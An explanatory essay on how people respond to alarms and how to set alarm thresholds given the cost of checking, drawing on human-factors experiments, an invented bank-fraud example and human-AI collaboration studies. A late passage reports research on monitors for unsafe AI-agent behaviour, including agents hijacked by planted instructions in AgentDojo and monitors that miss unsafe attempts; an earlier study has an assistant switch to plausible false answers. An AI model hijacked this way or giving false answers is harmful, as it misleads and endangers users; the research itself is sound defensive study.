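In the experiment without checks, the best policy for the 56 participants was to accept every alert if p was above 0.5 and ignore every alert if p was below 0.5. Most people did this when p was above 0.5. Of the 21 participants whose alerts had a predictive value of 0.7 or 0.9, 16 accepted at least 90% of them.

The 35 participants with weaker alerts split. By the second of two blocks of 100 containers, 16 of them ignored at least 90% of alerts, three accepted at least 90%, and the other 16 accepted some and ignored the rest. The average acceptance rate was about 16% at a predictive value of 0.1 and close to 100% at 0.7 and 0.9. Predictive value had a large effect, with a partial eta-squared of 0.54. (This statistic is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside.)

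When people stop responding to an alarm because it is so often false, researchers call it the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues point out that, with these pay-offs, ignoring alerts was the best response whenever p was below 0.5. Ignoring them also freed time for the other task, and participants with less reliable alerts placed more orders than those with more reliable ones.

The choices of people who mixed their responses are harder to justify. Earlier studies had found that many people accept roughly the same share of alerts as are true, which is called probability matching. The mixed responders here generally accepted somewhat more alerts than matching would imply: 20% at a predictive value of 0.1, 47% at 0.3, 66% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.7.

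Matching loses points. Someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones and accepts a share *a* of them is right with probability ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), where p is the share that are true. When p is 0.3, ignoring every alert gives the right answer 70% of the time, exact matching 58%, and accepting alerts at the observed rate of 47% only 51%. At the invented bank, where 15.4% of alerts are true, accepting a random 15.4% of them would cost an average of about 130 per alert, compared with 85 for accepting them all.

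Asking staff how much they trust an alarm is a poor way to predict these responses. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) analysed the same 56 participants and found that stated trust had a correlation of only 0.35 with acceptance rates, compared with 0.65 for participants' own estimates of how often alerts were true. Trust also didn't explain the link between those estimates and acceptance. Trust was lowest at a predictive value of 0.5, where alerts were least predictable, rather than at 0.1, where they were most often false. It would be better to ask staff how many of the last hundred alerts were real. The answers would need some correction, because participants overestimated how often alerts were true when the predictive value was lowest and underestimated it when the value was highest.

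### When a check took eight seconds

Another 80 participants did the same work but could also check the containers. To do so, they clicked a button, picked a container from a list and, after a two-second delay, saw a heat image that always showed whether the contents were sound. Each check took about eight seconds in total, during which they couldn't place orders.

Manzey and colleagues found that checking was the most common response in every group with a predictive value from 0.1 to 0.7, with no reliable difference among those four groups. Checking fell only at 0.9, where most responses were direct acceptances. Even there, no more than five of the 16 participants accepted nearly every alert without checking, and the rest checked a good number first. The researchers had expected checking to peak at 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, and to be lowest at 0.1 and 0.9, but it was not reliably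 lower at 0.1.

People kept checking even at a predictive value of 0.1, when nine in ten checks found nothing wrong, so the cry-wolf effect had nearly vanished. Of the 32 participants in the 0.1 and 0.3 groups, only two ignored more than half of their alerts in the second block, and none ignored 90%. Predictive value strongly affected direct acceptance (partial eta-squared 0.61) and checking (0.43), but had no statistically significant effect on ignoring, which was rare in every group.

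As a result, people made better decisions when the alerts were less reliable. They responded correctly to 98% of alerts when the probability that an alert was true was 0.1, and to 95% at 0.3, but to only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. The 87% is surprisingly low, because accepting every alert would have been right 90% of the time and checking was always right. Participants must have let at least 4% of the alerts at 0.9 pass without responding, perhaps because they were in the middle of an order when the five seconds ran out.

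Participants almost never checked green lights when 2% of them were wrong, but checked about 40% of them when 7% were wrong. At the 7% rate, letting a container pass on a green light had an expected loss of only 0.28 points, so a check would have been worth making only if it took away very few points. Distrust of silence also harms other work. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, studied alarms that missed some faults, and found that people with the least reliable alarm monitored the system more closely and did relatively worse on another task.

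### Whether all this checking was worth it

Over-checking means making checks that cost more than they are worth, so calling the participants over-checkers requires a value for c. Manzey and colleagues don't give one, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The calculation below is not theirs.

In the experiment without checks, participants whose alerts had a predictive value of 0.5 or below placed an average of 74.67 correct orders per block, worth 112 points. Converting that to points per second requires the length of a block, which the paper reports inconsistently. It gives about 13 minutes for 100 containers, but also a rate of about six containers a minute, at which 100 would take nearly 17 minutes. Wiczorek and Manzey's earlier report gives 7.5 containers a minute, which fits 13 minutes. At that rate, eight seconds of ordering was worth about 1.1 points and 14 seconds about 2.0. If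 the blocks lasted 17 minutes, the figures are 0.9 and 1.6.

With M and F both at 4, the checking range runs from c/4 to 1 − c/4. For the eight-second check, that is 0.28 to 0.72 at the higher price and 0.22 to 0.78 at the lower. People should therefore have ignored alerts at 0.1, accepted them at 0.9 and checked in between, though checking had only a slight advantage at 0.3 and 0.7. For the 14-second check, the range is 0.4 to 0.6 at the lower price, and at the higher price checking is never the best response.

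This estimate assumes that people cared only about average points, that accepting an alert took no time, and that every second spent on a check would otherwise have earned points at the average rate. The last assumption is doubtful. In the same three groups, participants who could check placed 60.51 orders per block, about 14 fewer than those who couldn't, and so lost about 21 points. Those groups faced 42 to 53 alerts per block. If people checked 40 of them, each check lost them about half a point rather than 1.1, presumably because they worked faster between checks.

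If a check costs half a point, checking is the best response to alerts with a predictive value between about 0.13 and 0.87. Checking at 0.1 is still a mistake, but a small one, because it costs 0.5 points and ignoring the alert loses 0.4 on average. If the 21 points also covered the checks on green lights, each check cost less than half a point, and checking at 0.1 might have been correct. The participants' continued checking at 0.1 is therefore weaker evidence of waste than it first appears, and their checks on green lights are clearer evidence.

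### A longer check and a heavier workload

For the next 60 participants, Manzey and colleagues made the check longer. For a full check, participants now had to call up a container's pressure as well as its temperature, which took about 14 seconds.

Overall, people checked alerts only slightly less often than in the eight-second experiment. The difference was statistically significant (partial eta-squared = 0.034) and didn't depend on predictive value. Checking was still the most common response at predictive values from 0.1 to 0.7, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alerts. Checks on green lights dropped more (partial eta-squared = 0.085), so when a check takes longer, people apparently give up checking green lights before they give up checking alerts.

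By the time-based estimate, people should have ignored alerts at 0.3 and accepted them at 0.7, so this was a serious departure from the rule. But the order counts again give reason to doubt that estimate. Participants with the 14-second check placed an average of 58.98 orders, and those with the eight-second check had placed 58.78 in their first block, so six more seconds per check made no visible difference to the other task. People may check almost regardless of how many points they lose by it, or the longer check may have taken more time without losing them many more points. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and with only 12 people in each group it could have missed a moderate shift at particular predictive values.

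Extra work reduced checking much more clearly than a longer check did. A further 60 participants also had to replace the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. At a predictive value of 0.1, people now ignored most alerts, and three of the 12 participants ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, they accepted most alerts without a check. Checking was the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5. Participants checked less overall than in the eight-second experiment, with a partial eta-squared of 0.133, about four times the value for the longer check.

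The table sets what people mostly did against the best responses under the time-based estimate of c.

| Predictive value | Best response, 8-second check | Most common response | Best response, 14-second check | Most common response | Most common response with the extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ignore | Check | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 0.3 | Check, narrowly | Check | Ignore | Check | Check |
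| 0.5 | Check | Check | Check, or no difference | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | Check, narrowly | Check | Accept | Check | Accept |
| 0.9 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Part of the workload effect is what the rule predicts. With the coolant task, participants earned about 163 points per block outside the alarm task, so eight seconds of their time was worth about 1.6 points by the same method as before. The checking range shrinks to about 0.4 to 0.6, and people did move towards ignoring at 0.1 and accepting at 0.7. (The coolant task involved some waiting, so 1.6 may be too high.)

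Cost can't be the whole explanation, however. By the same method, the 14-second check cost at least as much, and people kept making it. Perhaps people notice a task waiting on the screen more readily than a few extra seconds in a procedure they have already begun. Whatever the reason, to predict whether staff will check, a manager should consider both how long a check takes and what else they have to do.

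### Why people check weak alerts and accept strong ones

Someone who ignores an alert with a predictive value of 0.1 has a 10% chance of being wrong, as does someone who accepts an alert with a predictive value of 0.9. The pay-offs penalised the two mistakes equally, so under the rule people should check in both cases or in neither, whatever a check costs. Most participants instead accepted the risk of a needless rework but checked to avoid an equal risk of a miss. Under the extra workload, people still checked far more at 0.3 than at 0.7.

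Participants may have felt that a miss was worse than the points implied, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story could have had this effect. Checking at 0.1 makes sense if 0.1 × M is more than c, where M is the number of points lost by a miss and c is the number lost by a check. If c is 1.1, a participant who checks is acting as if a miss loses more than 11 points, nearly three times the stated figure. If c is only 0.5, M needs to be just over 5, which is not much more than the stated figure.

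Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tested this explanation by removing the danger. Their participants did a low-risk monitoring task with an "assistant system" whose cues were 90% correct for one group and 10% correct for the other. The result almost exactly matched the earlier pattern. People put a lot of effort into checking cues that were usually wrong and little into checking those that were usually right.

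Günzler and Manzey concluded that people have a general commission bias, meaning that they find it easier to make a mistake by following a system's cue than by going against it. Manzey and colleagues had raised a similar possibility and compared it to the "action bias" that other researchers have described in goalkeepers facing penalty kicks.

A later experiment fits that account less well. In Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students saw a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and had to say whether it contained a 3. A system classified each grid as "target" or "no target". The students could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the image for another three seconds. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one.

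The researchers told half of the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same for both groups. Students who were told they were screening for cancer rechecked more often, but the effect was modest (partial eta-squared 0.06) and appeared only with the system that gave many false alerts. The kind of cue had a larger effect (partial eta-squared 0.20). Students rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when the system was right 80% of the time for both.

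A bias towards following the system can't explain that, because accepting a "no target" verdict also follows the system. A simple preference for action can't explain it either, since both answers needed a click. Wiczorek and Meyer favour an aversion to missing things as the explanation. They also mention a flaw in their low-risk condition. Although they described the task as sorting tissue, students were still looking for a 3, so answering "tissue B" may still have felt like failing to find something.

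The flaw may help reconcile the two studies. People given something to look for may treat missing it as the worse mistake, even when there is no danger and the pay-offs are equal. A frightening story would then strengthen this tendency but not cause it. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) gave sixty students a task without checks. The students searched similar images for a "threat" after seeing a red or green cue. When the red cue was right only 75% of the time, they gave no weight to the green one, although it was right 90% of the time. A less accurate green cue didn't reduce their response to the red one. The researchers suggest that people are more afraid of misses than of false alerts, so losing confidence in the system first makes them less willing to do nothing. Manzey and colleagues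 found instead that their participants trusted green lights according to how often those lights were right, whatever the number of false alerts.

The doctors in the tuberculosis studies showed the opposite asymmetry and were reluctant to treat. Treatment can harm the patient, whereas sending a container for rework took one click. Manzey and colleagues say this ease may have made people more willing to accept strong alerts than they would be in a real plant.

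At the invented bank, the asymmetry would make analysts check alerts that the bank wants them to ignore. If a check costs 15, the bank should ignore alerts with a predictive value below about 0.017. An analyst who feels a miss as three times its real cost would check alerts down to about 0.006. The bank would pay for checks on all the alerts between those two values, unless the analyst was too busy with other work to make them.

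### How far the results carry over to real work

The participants were students who answered alerts for less than an hour, which is too short to produce the boredom and fatigue that come from a long run of false alerts. The only change over time was that people with the eight-second check ignored fewer alerts in the second block than in the first, the opposite of what fatigue would cause.

Faults were also frequent. Even the group with the least reliable alerts received about 42 per block, four of them true, so a participant who checked everything found a real fault about every three minutes. At the invented bank, if fraud were as rare as it is among European card payments, an analyst who spent 15 minutes on each alert would work for more than 90 hours between frauds. Experiments in which checking turns up a fault every few minutes can't show whether people would keep checking when real problems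 are that rare.

The check was also always right, and participants knew the true predictive value and the exact penalty for each mistake. Staff in a real organisation know much less, and a check that sometimes leaves them unsure is less attractive. Manzey and colleagues do not establish how accurate a check has to be before people use it as much as their participants did.

The experiments give some reason to expect that, where checks are available, people with time to spare will check too often and people without it will neglect weak alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, treat both as familiar problems with simple on-or-off alarms, with excessive checking reducing productivity and neglect reducing safety. They propose likelihood alarms as a remedy.

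### Experiments with AI answers

Recent experiments with AI systems mostly concern answers to questions, where checking means going back to the source. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the cost of checking, in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They asked 917 people questions about news and history that a set of videos could answer. They randomly assigned each participant short videos (under a minute) or long ones (one to five minutes), and some participants also had an AI assistant that had processed the videos.

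By the last of three rounds, participants with a helpful assistant gave 42% of their answers on the AI's word alone when the videos were short, and 59% when they were long and so took more time to check. Most of that difference came from people who watched the relevant part of short videos without asking the AI. When people asked the AI first, they went on to watch the relevant part for about 15% of answers with short videos and 14% with long ones. Once people had asked the AI, the extra time needed to check made little difference to whether they checked, as with the 14-second check.

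Video length made more difference in the last round, when the assistant switched to plausible false answers for some participants. Among those who asked the assistant first, people then watched the relevant part in 27% of cases with short videos and 20% with long ones. Some had evidently become suspicious, and more of them checked when the video was short. Most didn't check at all. Participants who hadn't watched the relevant part were right only about 20% of the time, but they were almost as confident as everyone else.

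These participants checked far less than the Berlin students, and the incentives may explain much of the gap. Møller and colleagues paid people for their time and describe no penalty for a wrong answer, so participants lost little by making a mistake. The assistant had also been right between 84% and 97% of the time in the first two rounds. Under the rule, people should accept an answer without checking when an error would lose them little and the answer is probably right. Longer videos also make it harder to answer without the AI, so video length changes more than the effort of checking.

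People check the references in AI answers even less often. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), the highest rates were for ChatGPT, where participants hovered over about 22% of references to see a preview and clicked through to about 12%. Participants used the easier check more often, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of effort, because a preview also reveals less and participants chose which check to use.

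In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which varied what a mistake costs, participants asked for AI advice much less often when they had money at stake. When they received the advice automatically, having money at stake made them more likely to override it, and their accuracy improved. The rule predicts a change in this direction when M rises, although overriding advice isn't the same as checking it.

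In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is reasonable if its confidence is well founded. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated the accuracy of their own information. An organisation that watched only effort might conclude that its staff trusted the AI too much, when their final judgements relied on it too little.

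Charging people a range of stated prices to check the same AI output would show directly how fast checking falls as c rises, but none of these experiments does this. A trial at Clemson University, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), comes close by varying the penalty for wrong answers in an object-counting task with AI recommendations. Its registry entry listed it as under way when last updated in September 2026.

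## Setting the alarm threshold to suit the cost of checking

Manzey and colleagues studied how people responded to an alarm with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate for every participant. An organisation that runs its own alarm can also change those rates by moving the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. The best threshold depends on what people do with the alerts, so it makes sense to treat the alarm and the person who answers it as one system.

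Let q be the probability of fraud that the bank's AI system gives a payment, and suppose the scores are calibrated. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is qM. If it raises an alert and an analyst makes a perfect check, the cost is c. The alert is therefore worth raising when

q > c/M

If staff accept every alert without a check, an alert costs (1 − q)F instead, and it is worth raising when

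q > F/(F + M)

These are the lower limit of the checking range and the break-even probability, which now determine which payments should produce an alert. At the bank, the threshold should be 1% when a check costs 9, 5% when it costs 45 and 10% when it costs 90. It stays at 10% at any higher cost, because the bank no longer checks payments.

Staff may also check some alerts and accept others. If they check a share k of alerts, chosen at random, and accept the rest, the threshold becomes

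(kc + (1 − k)F) / (M + (1 − k)F)

If a check costs 9 and staff accept half of the alerts unchecked, the threshold should be about 5.7%. An engineer who assumed that staff check every alert would set it at 1%, and the bank would block far too many genuine payments.

### How a threshold set for cheap checks fails

To see what a badly placed threshold costs, suppose the system gives the bank's 100,000 payments these (invented) scores.

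| Score | Payments | Frauds among them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 |
| 8% | 2,050 | 164 |
| 2% | 2,800 | 56 |
| About 0.1% | 94,150 | 100 |

A threshold of 1% flags the top four groups, giving the same 5,850 alerts as before, with the same average p of 0.154. Analysts who see only "alert" or "no alert" know that average but can't tell a payment scored 95% from one scored 2%, so the best they can do is give every alert the same response.

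The next table shows the total cost of each alarm when staff choose the best single response to its alerts. The last row is for an alarm with separate "check" and "act" levels. The totals leave out the 100 frauds with the lowest scores, which none of these alarms catches.

| Alarm | c = 9 | c = 45 | c = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1% | 52,650 (check) | 263,250 (check) | 495,000 (accept) |
| Threshold 5% | 77,850 (check) | 187,650 (check) | 271,000 (accept) |
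| Threshold 10% | 207,000 (check) | 230,000 (accept) | 230,000 (accept) |
| "Check" and "act" levels | 51,050 | 171,650 | 230,000 |

The 1% threshold works well when a check costs 9. When a check costs 90, the bank's best response at that threshold is to accept every alert, which blocks 4,950 genuine payments. More than half of those payments scored only 2%. If the bank raised the threshold to 10%, it would block 320 genuine payments and miss 220 more frauds, and the total cost would fall by more than half.

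If fraud is rarer, the same alarm fails in the opposite way. At a base rate of 0.3%, staff should ignore every alert once checks become too expensive, and the 270 flagged frauds they let through cost 243,000. Of these, 114 are in the top group, where the chance of fraud is still about 85%. If the threshold were 10% and staff accepted every alert, the cost would be about 92,000.

An on-or-off alarm also complicates the rule that the threshold should rise smoothly with c. With these scores, the bank should stop checking when c reaches about 59, well before 90. At that point, raising the threshold straight to 10% and accepting every payment costs less than continuing to check payments that are very likely to be fraudulent.

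### The best alarm for a person to work with

If the bank's system blocked payments by itself, its best threshold would be 10%. When an analyst can check each alert at a cost of 9, a 10% threshold costs nearly four times as much as a 1% threshold, because the analyst never sees 220 frauds that a check would have caught.

Sorkin and Woods reached the general form of this result in 1985. In their model, the alarm and the person both receive noisy information about the same process, and their errors partly overlap. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best hit and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. In the model, that threshold doesn't give the best performance for the alarm and the person together, which depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the person's strategy. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload. For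 the bank, that could mean a higher threshold when analysts have a backlog and a lower one when they have more time.

Such adjustments are hard to plan because a new threshold also changes how people respond. In the example, raising the threshold from 1% to 10% increases the average p from 0.154 to 0.68, and people accept more alerts when they know a larger share of them are true. A bank that measured its analysts' behaviour at the old threshold would have to measure it again at the new one.

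There is also a limit to how much an on-or-off alarm and a person can add to each other. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate it using d′, a standard measure of how well a detector separates real problems from harmless cases. (It is the distance between the average evidence in the two kinds of case, in standard deviations.) If the person has a sensitivity of d′ₕ and the alarm one of d′ₐ, and their errors are independent, the best they can achieve together is roughly

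√(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕ d′ₐ)

When the person and the alarm each have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. They could reach 1.41 if the alarm passed on its full evidence instead of a yes or no. When the person has a d′ of 1 and the alarm has 2, together they reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. The bank's alarm, with its hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5%, has a d′ of about 2.9. An analyst with a d′ of 1 would raise that by about 0.02, according to Meyer and Kuchar's formula.

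Even these small gains require the person to give the alarm the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar model this weight as the change in how much evidence the person demands when the alarm sounds. A person can do worse than they would without an alarm if they trust a weak one too much, or worse than the alarm alone if they trust a strong one too little. The risk is greatest when either the person or the alarm is much better than the other. In most of the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people adjusted too little. In one, however, a highly valid cue led people to pay less attention to their own evidence, although that evidence was still the better guide.

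The calculation assumes that a person judges only the evidence already in front of them, and that doing so costs nothing. It is therefore a reason not to pay analysts for a second opinion on the same evidence, but it does not count against checks that bring in new evidence.

### An alarm with a level for checking

The bank can get more from its scores by having the system show which response each payment needs. If the checking range is open, choosing the cheapest response for each payment gives an alarm with these levels:

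- **silent** when q is below c/M
- **"check"** when q is between c/M and 1 − c/F
- **"act"** when q is above 1 − c/F

The "check" level is the checking range, so it shrinks as checks become more expensive and disappears when a check costs 90. That leaves only the "act" level, with a threshold of 10%.

In the example, the additional level saves about 3% of the total cost when c is 9, about 9% when c is 45, and nothing when c is 90. The saving peaks at about 12% when c is near 59. It is small when c is very low because checking every alert then adds little cost, and it disappears when c is so high that no alert is worth checking.

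Another alert level is useful only if it changes what someone does. If staff will check every payment at the "check" level, splitting that level into "possible fraud" and "probable fraud" saves nothing on any one alert. People who cannot check therefore need only one threshold, at the break-even probability.

### Whether extra levels helped in experiments

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988 and tested one on people who did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. They found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to the load.

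Later experiments in the simulated chemical plant show how people respond to each level. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes one that predates the paper. Participants with an on-or-off alarm responded to about 70% of its alerts, although only 43% of the alerts were true. With a three-level alarm (green, yellow and red), participants responded to 99% of red alerts, of which 88% were true, and to 31% of yellow alerts, of which 29% were true. They ignored more alerts overall with the three-level alarm, but most of the alerts they ignored were false.

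Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then compared on-or-off, three-level and four-level alarms in a study of 44 students, who could not check the alerts. Each alarm gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, and students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a needless repair.

| Alarm | Alerts of each kind | Share true | Alerts people responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-or-off | 68 red | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
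| | 52 yellow | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 18 amber | 50% | 12 |
| | 34 yellow | 18% | 1 |

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-level alarm and the most with the on-or-off alarm. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and misses did not differ significantly.

With break-even at 50%, the fourth level wouldn't have reduced wrong decisions if people had followed the best policy. For the three-level alarm, that policy is to repair after every red alert and ignore every yellow one, which gives about 17 wrong decisions. The best policy for the four-level alarm also gives about 17, because it makes no difference whether people respond to an amber alert. People's actual response counts imply about 35 wrong decisions with the on-or-off alarm, 22 with three levels and 18 with four, assuming they chose at random among alerts of the same colour.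 The fourth level apparently helped because people ignored nearly all the weak alerts instead of responding to some of them.

A simpler on-or-off alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases might do as well, since it would also give about 17 wrong decisions if people accepted every alert. Wiczorek and colleagues raise this possibility because their participants treated yellow alerts almost like green lights. They also cite an experiment by Merkel and Wiczorek in which a higher threshold made people more willing to respond to alerts without changing the total number of misses.

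*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two studies in which participants could check alarms and the researchers varied the cost of checking. The rule predicts that extra alarm levels become more useful as this cost rises, until a well-placed single threshold does just as well. With the alarms in the table above, for example, the extra levels should save about 9% when a check costs a fifth as much as a mistake, and more than a third when it costs two-fifths as much. But the researchers found no benefit of likelihood alarms over on-or-off alarms when they raised the cost of checking. Changing the proportions of the different alerts also made no difference to performance.

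This result is evidence against relying on a "check" level to get people to follow the rule. Perhaps participants kept checking despite the cost, as participants did in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, and so had little use for the extra information. A bank that wants payments at the "act" level blocked without a check may need to have the system block them automatically.

Two other experiments, by Wickens and Colcombe, also give reason for caution. They found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one for their student pilots. They also concluded that alarms prone to misses did more harm than alarms prone to false alerts, and that a ratio of four false alerts to each miss had improved accuracy. Favouring false alerts over misses seems to conflict with the case for higher thresholds, but the rule also favours a low threshold when checks are quick, and a pilot can probably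 check a traffic alert with a glance at the display.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026), people searched images of baggage with an AI system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With on-or-off advice, their sensitivity rose with the system's accuracy. With four levels of advice, sensitivity rose from 70% to 80% accuracy but fell at 90%, perhaps because hedged advice from an accurate system gave people more to think about without helping them. Each level of accuracy had only six usable participants, so the fall may not be real.

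### Deciding which cases a person should see

The formulas for the threshold assume that the bank knows how accurate a human check is. Agarwal and colleagues measure this directly by estimating V(x), the probability that a person who sees an AI score of x gives the right answer. The AI's answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide if V(x) is higher than this probability, and the AI should decide if it is lower. The method doesn't need a theory of why people respond as they do, because V(x) reflects their effort, their biases and whatever else they know. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the score they see, and not on how the organisation chose which cases to show them.

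In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Each person judged 30 statements, saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI.

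Despite the similar average, results differed greatly between cases. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points better than a coin toss. When the AI was confident, they did worse than they would have by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it gave a probability of 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort did much less harm than people's overconfidence in their own information.

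Under the resulting policy, the AI decides when its probability is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and cases in between go to a person along with the AI's probability. In September 2024, the researchers tested this and four other policies on new participants.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
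| People decide everything and see one of three AI signals | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The recommended split was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. It also cut human time by more than half. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added about four seconds per statement, averaged over all statements, and the 0.2-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Three signals worked as well as exact probabilities, which is encouraging for likelihood alarms with few levels.

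Agarwal and colleagues chose this policy for accuracy alone and did not count the cost of people's time, although their method allows for it. Including that cost would narrow the range of cases that go to a person. At a probability of 0.5, a person prevents 12 mistakes in every 100 cases, so a human check there is worthwhile only if it costs less than 12% of what a mistake costs. People prevent fewer mistakes at most other probabilities in the range, so they should decide fewer of those cases, or none.

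A better AI has a similar effect. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers combined their estimate of V(x) with scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right 86.4% of the time when it could search the web. They predicted that, with the same amateur fact-checkers, the best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to a person, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but accuracy would be only 0.4 points higher than with no people at all. If the fact-checkers decided everything with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83%. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that radiologists judged their own information more accurately but gave the AI's too little weight, so V(x) has to be measured again for each kind of worker.

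### Thresholds set by a false-alarm budget

Developers of monitors for AI agents often start instead with a false-alarm budget, the share of harmless cases that may trigger an alert, and choose the threshold that catches the most problems within it. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) uses budgets of 5% and 10% to test monitors that predict unsafe behaviour from a language model's internal activity. Gao gives the cost of needless reviews and blocks as the reason for having a budget, but doesn't measure that cost.

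Choosing a false-alarm budget still means assuming a cost of checking and a base rate, even if someone picks 5% because it is a familiar number. With the bank's invented scores, the best threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5% when a check costs 9, about 2.2% when it costs 45 and 0.3% when it costs 90. If only 0.3% of payments are fraudulent and a check costs 9, the best rate falls from 5% to about 2.2%.

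A false-alarm budget can also produce far more alerts than it seems to allow. Gao points out that if a monitor has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step of a ten-step task, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one alert. With twenty steps, the figure is 64%. If someone has to review each flagged task, the amount of review work depends on these percentages, not on the 5%.

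The same problem arises with alarms that run continuously. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hazards they can't see. With false alarms budgeted at 1%, 2% and 5% of short time windows, the system gave 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of safe driving. That is about one a minute at the strictest budget and one every 14 seconds at the loosest, though the estimates come from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

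A threshold that stays within the false-alarm budget in development may exceed it in use. In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, where planted instructions try to hijack an AI agent, thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20%. At the 5% setting, one monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, even though it scored an unsafe attempt higher than a safe one about 92% of the time. The 5% budget was much too strict if reviews take little effort and a hijacked agent can do serious harm, but nobody can judge that without figures for the effort and the harm.

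Developers also need enough harmless cases to set the threshold reliably. Gao calculates that they need at least 59 independent ones to be 95% confident of meeting a 5% budget. One of the test sets had only 23, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold.

### What people will pay for a better warning

Organisations also choose which alarm to buy, and people may not judge the value of accuracy well. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked 207 people in a laboratory at the University of Arkansas what they would pay for warnings of different quality. A black ball cost participants $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection, so M was $15 and F was $5. Participants knew the chance of a black ball (10% to 50%) and each warning's rates of false alarms and misses.

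For someone who cares only about average winnings, a warning is worth

the smaller of πM and (1 − π)F, minus πmM, minus (1 − π)fF

where π is the base rate, m the share of real problems that the warning misses and f its false-alarm rate. If the result is negative, the warning is worth nothing. At a base rate of 10%, a perfect warning is worth $1.50. A warning that never misses but gives a false alarm in a third of harmless cases is worth nothing, because nine cases in ten are harmless.

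On average, people offered amounts close to these values, but only 22% of individual offers were within 50 cents. When the base rate was 10% or 20%, people overpaid by an average of 61 cents for warnings whose only errors were false alarms. When black balls were more common, they didn't reduce their offers enough for misses. Ugarov and colleagues found that neither attitudes to risk nor mistakes in calculating probabilities fully explained this. They think people treated the two kinds of error the same, without allowing for how often each would occur.

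If the same habit holds at the much lower base rates of fraud or network attacks, buyers will accept too many false alarms. The experiment had no option to check alerts, and the cost of checking changes how much an improvement in either rate is worth. Suppose the bank's analysts check every alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4% would save 990 checks per 100,000 payments, while raising the hit rate from 90% to 91% would catch 10 more frauds. When a check costs 9, each improvement is worth 8,910. When a check costs 45, cutting the false-alarm rate is worth 44,550 and raising the hit rate only 8,550.

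## Sharing limited checking time among many alerts

A bank that sets its alarm threshold by the price of a check assumes it can buy as many checks as it likes. But on a given day it has a fixed number of analysts, and the time they spend on one alert isn't available for another. A check that saves more than it costs can still be a poor choice if it replaces a better one.

### What a minute of checking is worth

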